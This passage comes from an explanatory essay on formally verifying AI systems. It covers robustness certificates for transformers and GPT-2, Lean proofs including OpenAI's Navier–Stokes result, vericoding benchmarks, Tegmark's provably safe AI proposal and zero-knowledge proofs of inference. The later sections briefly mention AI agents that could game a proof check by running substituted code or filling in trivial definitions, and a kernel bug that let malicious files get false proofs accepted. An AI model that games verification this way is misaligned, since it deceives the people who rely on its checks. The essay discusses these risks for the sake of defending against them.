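Huang and colleagues tested their blends on transformers with one to three layers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. The reviews come from Yelp and from SST, a collection of film reviews. In each test, the numbers that represent one word could vary by up to ε, and the verifier searched for the largest ε at which it could prove that the verdict stays the same. These are the average radii:

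| Layers | Yelp, 2020 method | Yelp, adjusted blends | SST, 2020 method | SST, adjusted blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0275 | 0.0346 | 0.0348 |
| 2 | 0.0164 | 0.0173 | 0.0244 | 0.0249 |
| 3 | 0.0103 | 0.0112 | 0.0204 | 0.0210 |

The new method did better in over 85% of cases, but mostly by a few per cent. Going from one layer to three had a much larger effect, cutting the provable radius on Yelp by more than half. The deeper models may be less robust, or the bounds may get looser with depth. The new method took up to 100 seconds to check one radius for a three-layer model, compared with 21 for the 2020 method. Huang and colleagues left out experiments in which more than three words vary, because the provable radii became too small to compare.

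Liu and colleagues tested models with up to six layers and found larger gains. In the best cases, their radii were 3.6 times those of the 2020 method for six layers, and about 2.7 times for TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. They also measured distance differently, by adding up the changes to all the numbers. Except for TinyBERT, their models use a simplified normalisation that never divides by the standard deviation, which avoids one of the main difficulties.

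In both papers, the property is that a positive review stays positive. That is local robustness again, with word embeddings in place of pixels.

### A circuit that matches a program

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves something closer to a rule about text, but only for a fixed list of prompts. The model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Its two tasks are to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double, and to close a bracket with the matching kind. Each task has 128 possible inputs.

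Somani first extracts a circuit, meaning a few of the model's internal connections with all the others set to zero. The circuit for quotation marks has three connections and the one for brackets has six. A short program P gives the right answer for every input. The specification is

for every prompt x in D: the circuit's choice for x is P(x),

where D is the set of 128 inputs and the choice is between the two possible closing marks. Somani proved this for both circuits. With so few inputs, simply running the circuit on all of them would settle the same question, as Somani acknowledges. The solver was more useful for a second property, which covers infinitely many cases: no change of up to 0.01 to each number in the circuit's final internal list alters the choice.

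Normalisation made verification harder even here. Somani's first model used a piecewise linear substitute for it. In a retrained copy of that model, the second property remained undecided for half of the inputs, even for changes of 0.001. A copy without any normalisation passed for every size of change tested.

Somani also tried this with a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. This required replacing softmax with a piecewise linear function, removing all 25 normalisation steps and replacing the attention heads in the circuit with short programs that select tokens by identity and position. The resulting circuit for quotation marks has three connections and passed every check on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. For brackets, which follow the same logic, the only exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

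The proof about quotation marks therefore applies to a rebuilt model, and Somani is open about this: "we must build the object we can verify." It also avoids the problem of bounding attention. The attention steps run on one listed prompt at a time, in exact fractions, and only the final list of numbers can vary. From there, the scores are linear. If the right mark leads by m, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the differences between the output weights of the two marks, the choice can't change as long as

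m > ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

Somani found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts, so the rule does not hold for all text.

### Attention in the original GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues leave GPT-2 unchanged and let every number that represents a token vary continuously by up to ε, for all tokens at once. They mainly ask whether a given attention head still attends most to the same token throughout this region.

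Like PyRAT and CORA, they use a zonotope. Multiplying two of its values produces squares and products of the shared unknowns, which lie between −1 and 1. CROWN would replace these with planes, whereas Zhang and colleagues keep them. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so they only have to show that every other token's score stays below that of the top target. Suppose the difference between two scores is

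−1 + 0.3α₁ + 0.2α₁² − 0.4α₂² + 0.1α₁α₂.

A square lies between 0 and 1, so the term with −0.4 can't raise the total. The other terms add at most 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The difference is therefore at most −0.4, so the top target can't change. GPT-2 normalises each list before computing the scores, which adds another error term to the bound.

GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and head 0.10 means head 10 in layer 0, the first layer. Earlier research by Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified heads 0.1 and 0.10 as heads that find an earlier occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues checked both on 60 prompts that mention a name twice. On the unchanged prompts, head 0.10 picked out the earlier mention in all 60 and head 0.1 in 36. They could then prove that the top target stays the same in these shares of the prompts:

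| Radius | Head 0.10 | Head 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

This suggests that two heads with the same label respond quite differently to small changes in their inputs, but the bounds for head 0.1 may be too loose.

A more stable attention head can be less useful. In a tiny model with two heads, Zhang and colleagues found that the head with the more stable target contributed less, because the task required attention to change with the input. When they used certificates to choose which head to remove, the remaining one-head models averaged 84.5% accuracy under attack across 20 training runs, compared with 78.5% when they used the usual gradient-based measure.

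### Deeper layers

For later layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate everything that comes before with a single linear function of the input. For eight tokens with 768 numbers each, that function has 6,144 inputs. They keep the 128 most influential ones and add an allowance for the rest and for the error of the approximation. The table gives the share of top targets that each method certified, and the share that survived a search for counterexamples:

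| Model and layer | Radius | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | Intervals | Survived attack | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 4.2% | 21.9% | 62.5% | not given |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

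The contrast between 47.9% and 0.2% overstates the advance. The CROWN version in this comparison doesn't optimise its bounds, and it treats the 64 products in each score separately, so it misses cancellations between them. Plain intervals applied to the whole score keep those cancellations and reach 26.9%. The samples are also small, with five inputs of eight tokens each for layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 and a single input for layer 2.

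They also tested whether the whole model's most likely next token stays ahead of the other 50,256 in the vocabulary. Their method certified this for 92% of 50 inputs at radius 0.001 and 40% at radius 0.002. Attacks failed to change the prediction for 96% of inputs at radius 0.001 and 90% at radius 0.002.

### How much the certificates guarantee

The next-token and deeper-layer results both depend on an estimate of the linear approximation's maximum error. Zhang and colleagues run the model at random points in the region and multiply the largest deviation they find by a safety factor. They used 20 points for one part of the next-token test, and the worst point in a region with thousands of dimensions could easily be far from all of them. Much longer searches failed to find the failures planted in SoundnessBench's networks, which are much smaller.

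With a safety factor of 1.5, two of the next-token certificates for GPT-2 were false, because an attack changed the prediction. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2 and then found no false certificates among 450 checks of whole-model outputs, 150 on GPT-2 and 300 on BERT-tiny. That is good evidence that false certificates are uncommon, but a method whose safety factor comes from trial and error isn't sound in the usual sense. A guaranteed limit on the error exists, but in a small test model it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. An estimate can be far below a guaranteed limit and still be too low, although Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that theirs is safe.

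The results for layer 0 don't need this estimate, so the 95% for head 0.10 has a firmer basis. Zhang and colleagues also report a puzzling result for the same layer, on whether a head's top target keeps at least a fifth of the attention weight. They certified this in 95.4% of 480 cases at radius 0.001, although only 89.0% survived their attacks. At 0.005, the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%. A sound method can't certify a case in which an attack succeeds, so if both figures refer to the same cases, at least 31 certificates are false at the smaller radius and 195 at the larger one. That would contradict their statement that the paper contains no unsound results. The top-target certificates come from a different calculation and may be unaffected, but someone should check them independently.

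The regions are tiny, even if every certificate is correct. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny and found that the closest two are 0.030 apart, so a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the smallest possible word change. GPT-2's embeddings may be spaced differently. If their spacing is similar, each region contains exactly one text that a user could type, and running the model once on that text would show what it does. The certificate would then matter only for someone who can alter the embeddings directly, such as an attacker with access to the model's internals.

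For BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues also built regions up to 3,500 times as wide, each containing five paraphrases of a sentence. In the first layer, one head kept its top target in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the sentence, and the other in 0% to 57%. They report no such results for GPT-2.

### Real synonyms

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do use word changes with GPT-2, but they verify one layer at a time. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model in a form that is easier to interpret. If such a network has a feature for "growing a pathogen", for example, a safety auditor could use it to flag a request. This only works if the replacement closely matches the original, so the specification is

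for every h in H: no number in M(h) − R(h) is larger than δ or smaller than −δ,

where M is the original part, R is its replacement and H is a region of internal values that synonyms can produce.

For one replacement network in layer 1, the proven limit on the difference averaged below 1. That is not very reassuring, because replacing words with synonyms also changes the model's own values by about that much. In layer 6, special training reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features for a sentence provably stayed in the top 20.

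Ladner and Althoff couldn't calculate H from the input text because current verifiers don't scale to the full model. Instead, they built H by running GPT-2 on altered sentences and enclosing the internal values they observed. They propose verifying each layer separately, then showing that everything one layer can output fits inside the region verified for the next. For layer 6, the region they can currently handle is about five times too small.

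They also report that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases. In those cases the prediction is not robust to synonyms, so no verifier could prove that it is. It is also unclear whether the prediction should be robust, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation, and a word's synonyms can depend on context. "Culture", for example, has different synonyms in biology than in an office.

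### The distance to current models

Leading commercial developers generally don't publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-2 medium has three times as many as GPT-2, yet Zhang and colleagues needed about 120 times as long per input for the same layer, while using half the radius. Running time may grow differently with better software, but three-quarters of an hour for one layer and eight tokens leaves little room to scale to much larger models.

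Longer inputs also make verification harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens in 2024. An attention head that compares each token with itself and every other token computes 64 scores for eight tokens and a trillion for a million tokens. The input region also grows, from 6,144 numbers to several billion.

Checking prompts one by one isn't feasible either. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens, and Somani's largest list has 1,280. A guarantee about the next token also covers only one step of a chatbot's response. The chatbot produces hundreds of tokens, usually picking each one partly at random and adding it to the input for the next.

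### What to prove about a language model

Even if a verifier could check any network against any specification within a second, someone would still have to define the acceptable outputs. Somani could do this for quotation marks because a short program gives the right answer, but nobody has such a program for "honest" or "harmless".

Whether an answer is honest or harmful depends on facts outside the text. "The pharmacy is open" may be true at noon and false at midnight, and a speaker who gets it wrong may be lying or mistaken. A specification that lists acceptable answers for each prompt doesn't include the time or what the speaker had reason to believe. Similarly, a nurse and a poisoner can ask about the lethal dose of a drug in the same words, so a specification that allows the figure for the nurse must also allow it for the poisoner.

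A developer could use a second network as the judge. If f is the language model and h is a classifier that scores answers for harmlessness, the specification could be

for every prompt x in X: h(f(x)) ≥ 0.9.

The requirement that a classifier h approve every answer from the language model is precise, and a perfect verifier could prove or disprove it. But a proof wouldn't guarantee that the answers are harmless. If h gives a high score to a harmful text that its training data didn't cover, the language model could produce that text and still satisfy the specification. The specification relies on h to define harm, and h is itself a network without a formal specification.

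Narrower rules are easier to write. For example, "the output never contains this password" is an exact rule, but a simple text filter can enforce it without any proof about the network. Neither the filter nor a proof of the rule would stop the model from spelling the password backwards.

The disclosure rule behind safeNLP fits into one sentence, and a fixed reply takes care of the output, but it is still hard to define all the ways a person might ask whether they are talking to a machine. Casadio and colleagues had to replace that set with boxes around sentences they already had. A faster verifier would prove more about those boxes, but it would not make them match the full set of questions any better.

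Some kinds of text do have exact rules, such as mathematical proofs in a language that a computer can check.

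## Checking single outputs instead of the network

If a language model writes a mathematical proof in such a language, people can rely on the proof without verifying the model. A small program called a proof checker reads the proof and accepts or rejects it. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so the model's training doesn't matter, nor does whether its developer keeps the weights secret. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, now calls language models and proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven", although he had earlier left formal methods for software testing after twelve years because the methods didn't scale.

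An accepted proof covers only one output and gives no information about the model's next answer, although the theorem in that output can cover infinitely many cases.

### A short proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write theorems and proofs. Here is the claim that f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is at most 1.25, with a proof:

```
theorem f_bound (x : ℝ) : max 0 x - max 0 (x - 1) ≤ 5/4 := by
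  have h₁ : 0 ≤ max 0 (x - 1) := le_max_left _ _
  have h₂ : x - 1 ≤ max 0 (x - 1) := le_max_right _ _
  have h₃ : max 0 x ≤ 1 + max 0 (x - 1) :=
    max_le (by linarith) (by linarith)
  linarith
```

The statement is the part of the first line before ":=", and it covers every real number x, not only those from −1 to 2. The rest is the proof. Lines h₁ and h₂ use a fact from Lean's mathematical library, that the maximum of two numbers is at least as large as each of them. Line h₃ uses another fact from the library, that the maximum of two numbers is at most a given number if both of them are. The last line subtracts max 0 (x − 1) from both sides of h₃, which gives an upper bound of 1.

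"linarith" calls a tactic, a program that searches for a proof of a linear inequality. Bugs in the tactic don't endanger the result, because Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of the proof that the tactic produces. If someone changed 5/4 to 1/2, linarith would fail, and so would any other attempt, since f(1) = 1. But a rejected proof doesn't show that a statement is false, because the proof of a true statement may have a gap.

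### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth or the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced that the speed can become infinite.

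OpenAI proved that for every viscosity ν above 0 there are a smooth outside force f, a velocity u and a pressure p with

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, ∇ · u = 0, and u = 0 at time 0,

such that the motion is smooth before time 1 and the energy stays bounded, but the highest speed in the fluid has no limit as time approaches 1. The first equation is Newton's second law for a fluid, with νΔu for friction and ∇p for pressure. The second requires that the fluid can't be compressed, and the third that it starts at rest.

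OpenAI launched its agents on September 1 using an internal model that was still in training. It asked some groups to prove that solutions stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

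None of the methods in the earlier cases could have verified these agents. The model was far too large, its weights were secret and still changing, and nobody has a specification for "reasons correctly about fluids". But a mathematician who doubts the result can check it using only the Lean files. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* provides these files and instructions for checking them independently. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm also comes with a Lean proof.

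The proof doesn't have to be pleasant to read either. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to prove a related result about fluids without friction. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Buckmaster called the first version the most horrendous proof he had ever read, but by August 22 they had a version that Lean accepted.

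Checking a proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from work he did using its models. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from his use of its models had helped improve them. Resolving this would require records, as with other claims about training data.

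### Whether the statement is the intended one

Lean's kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement and every definition it uses express what they meant. Quanta Magazine calls this the crucial part of verification that humans must still do.

The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem offers four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force. Most experts had wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof answers the official question but needs a contrived force unlike anything in nature. About ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a different, heavily AI-assisted proof without an outside force,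 which Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

So the September proof was sound, but the question's wording didn't fully match its purpose. Charles Fefferman, a leading mathematician, wrote that wording in 2000 for a famous prize, and ordinary software specifications get much less scrutiny than it did.

A question can also allow an answer that is correct but useless. The documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging submitted proofs, gives an example in which a solver must define a statement S and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to S. S is meant to be simply "true" or "false". But the solver can define S as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever solvers may fill in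 definitions.

### Whether the checker is right

How carefully someone should check a proof depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to trick the user. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category and describes four levels of checking:

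| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Finds gaps in this proof and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Finds gaps in earlier results the proof relies on, and assumptions someone has added |
| lean4checker | Finds theorems that someone slipped in without the kernel's approval |
| Comparator | Protects against a changed statement and against attacks on the user's computer |

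The list of axioms matters because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The editor can still show check marks beside a theorem that relies on an earlier result ending in "sorry".

Lean files can run arbitrary code during the build, so the highest level needs more than a kernel. With Comparator, the user writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports the proof. It then compares the theorem statements in the two files and the definitions behind them, checks the axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

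In July 2026, Ramana Kumar discovered a bug that allowed a malicious file to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the attack worked even with Comparator. An independently written kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The developers have fixed both bugs, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files use a later version of Lean.

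Proof checkers and neural network verifiers have both had soundness bugs, but a bug in a proof checker is easier to recover from. Once the checker is repaired, anyone can use it to recheck a saved proof without repeating the search that found it. Some network verifiers now record proofs of their results for the same reason.

### Programs that come with proofs

A proof can also show that a program meets a specification. As with a network, the specification requires that for every input that meets a precondition, the output meets a postcondition. But here a language model can write the program as well as the proof, so it can produce code that is easy to prove correct.

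Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested ordinary language models on those that passed their quality checks. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure:

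| Language | Specifications | Left after quality checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |

The difference is probably due in part to the automatic solver in Dafny and Verus, which fills in many proof steps, while Lean usually needs more of them spelled out. The tasks also differ, since more than half of those in Lean come from a collection that the other two languages lack.

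Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering some lines can make a previously successful proof fail, because the solver then searches in a different order. Amazon, a heavy user of Dafny, has reported this problem in its own projects.

Most of the 2025 tasks required a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., August 2026) tested agents on 43 whole projects in Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. A change to one function can break proofs in other files, so the agents had to keep the whole project consistent. The best agent fully solved 27 projects. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. On these, the agents tended to work on one specification at a time instead of first building a library of reusable results.

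Agents have done better on some existing projects. In Kan (2026), *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 lemmas of reglang, a library written in the proof language Coq, without help from an expert. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of them.

Operating systems are a harder test. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and its original verification took about 20 person-years and some 200,000 lines of proof. According to Donaldson, adding one feature later took another person-year of proof repairs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run locally, to write such proofs. It proved 341 of 660 important seL4 theorems kept out of its training data. People had already worked out what to prove and supplied the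 definitions and earlier results, which is a large part of the work in a new project.

### What verified programs leave out

*AxDafny* (2026) shows how much a specification can omit. Its agent solved 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems with code that Dafny accepted. The researchers then translated the 52 programs into Python and ran the problems' original tests. Only 6 passed. The others gave no wrong answers, but 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The specifications didn't limit time or memory, so the agent could write simple, slow code.

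A proof also has to be about the program that runs. To make programs faster, Lean lets users annotate a function so that a different version runs in its place. The proof then covers only the original function, and the user has to trust that the replacement does the same thing. Ye and colleagues checked for such replacements when they graded the agents, because an agent could prove something about harmless code and run different code.

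Users must also rely only on what was checked. OpenAI's agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet while they worked, and Lean's acceptance of their proof doesn't show what else they did with those tools. OpenAI relied on isolation and monitoring for that. Likewise, a model's English explanation of its verified program may be wrong.

### Can models write the specifications?

A specification for a program that sorts a list has to require that each number in the output is at most the next, and that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input. With only the first requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification.

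Such gaps occur in benchmarks that experts have reviewed. Bursuc and colleagues checked a random sample of their translations and found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that the researchers' manual review had missed.

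In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write the specifications themselves. They gave each model a description and a correct program for each of 164 small programming problems. A good specification should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. They had about 756 examples of correct outputs per problem, and they got wrong outputs by making small changes to the correct program and collecting ten outputs that differed from the right answer. A model then tried to prove in Rocq (formerly Coq) that the specification accepted each example.

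Of the six models Yang and colleagues tested, the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications that passed, or 28%. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote 2. The models are probably better at writing specifications than these numbers suggest. Even with specifications that experts had written and cross-checked, the best model could complete the proofs for all the correct outputs in only 50 of 164 cases, so a specification can fail the test because the model that checks it is poor at proving. Even the newest of the six models are also about a year old, and proving has improved quickly since.

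Developers can run examples against a specification before relying on it. The system in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) does this with the examples in the problem description, in addition to the proof. Examples can show that a specification is wrong but not that it is complete, and testing a network has the same limitation.

### Tegmark's proposal

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped create the vericoding benchmark, proposes in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that people stop deploying their most powerful networks directly. The networks would instead learn new algorithms and write them out as conventional programs with proofs. People would write the specification, check the proof and run only the program. Tegmark compares this to asking a brilliant engineer for the code to steer a rocket instead of putting the engineer in the cockpit.

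The plan is attractive for safety because it doesn't matter whether the network is honest, as long as the checker is sound and the specification is complete. Tegmark says a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, so people could understand the part they have to trust even if the program and its proof were far too long to read.

Tegmark supports the plan with the benchmark's results, including a rise in the success rate for proving existing code correct from 68% to 96% in a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts every task that at least one of several models solved, and the best single model reached about 89%. In these tasks, the models only had to restore missing hints in Dafny programs.

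A more basic uncertainty is how much of a network's knowledge can be written as a program. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, so that a system close to superintelligence could export much of its knowledge as programs, but nobody has shown this. An algorithm for steering a rocket fits the plan well, because engineers can state where the rocket should go and have good equations for how it moves. Recognising stop signs and answering most chatbot questions don't fit it, because a conventional program for these tasks would also lack a complete specification.

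Critics have focused on whether proofs can cover the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee something about the world only to the extent that a mathematical model describes the world accurately. He doubts that anyone can build such a model for the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered diseases. It would have to predict what a new molecule does in a human body, and even with perfect equations, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

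Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark, accept part of this point in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposed framework has three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification under the world model. The proof can guarantee a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty, and the world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. Engineers also use imperfect models to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and they leave a margin for error.

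The comparison with bridges works for systems whose physics people understand, but it is less convincing for a program that gives medical advice or negotiates with people, where no one knows how large the margin should be. A powerful optimiser makes this worse because it may find the cases where the model is wrong, much as the AxDafny agent produced programs that were correct but unusably slow. Dickson's objection therefore limits what Tegmark's plan can cover, but it doesn't count against using it for cryptography, operating systems or file formats, where most of the requirements concern the program's own inputs and outputs.

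### Proving which model produced an output

Most outputs have no formal specification to check them against, but cryptography can still establish which network they came from. This is useful if a company promises to answer with a particular model but could save money by substituting a cheaper one.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and the company can't feasibly find other weights that match it. For an input x and an output y, the company then proves this statement:

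there are weights θ that match the commitment and for which f(x; θ) = y.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the user that the statement is true without revealing θ.

To construct one, the company has to turn the network's calculation into equations between whole numbers. A ReLU, for example, becomes three conditions. The number a equals ReLU(z) exactly when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

Smooth functions such as softmax need approximations or tables of precomputed values. The proof therefore covers a rounded version of the network, whose outputs can differ slightly from the original's.

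The user doesn't have to repeat the calculation, because random checks can test large parts of it at once. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, gives C. Recomputing C the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The user can instead pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results almost always differ. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar tests to numbers that the prover has committed to but not revealed.

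Producing the proof still takes much longer than running the model. zkGPT, a system that Wenjie Qu and colleagues presented in 2025, takes under 25 seconds to prove an inference by the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which normally runs in a fraction of a second. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model a thousand times larger would need about seven hours on the same hardware. Better methods or more machines could reduce that time. For instance, different machines can work on different layers at the same time, as long as their proofs agree on the values that pass between the layers.

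A valid proof of this kind doesn't show that the answer is right. The network g from the first example breaks its limit of 1.25 with a narrow spike, yet its owner could give a valid zero-knowledge proof that g(1.25) = 1.5. Likewise, if a language model invents a court case, its developer can prove that the committed model produced that output.

Combined with verification, however, such proofs would remove the need to assume that the weights in use are the verified ones. If an evaluator verifies the committed network and publishes the commitment, users can check that each later answer comes from the same weights. The evaluator would have to verify the rounded version of the network, because that version produces the answers.

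The evaluator may not need to see the weights. A developer could run a verifier privately and then prove in zero knowledge that the verifier's argument is correct for the committed network. *FairProof* (Yadav, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) does this for fairness. For example, when a network decides on a loan, the applicant receives a certificate that the decision would be the same for anyone sufficiently similar, regardless of attributes such as race or sex. This is a form of local robustness. Yadav and colleagues demonstrated the method on small, fully connected ReLU networks. In a larger network, bounding the neurons would again be difficult, and the cryptography would require additional computation.
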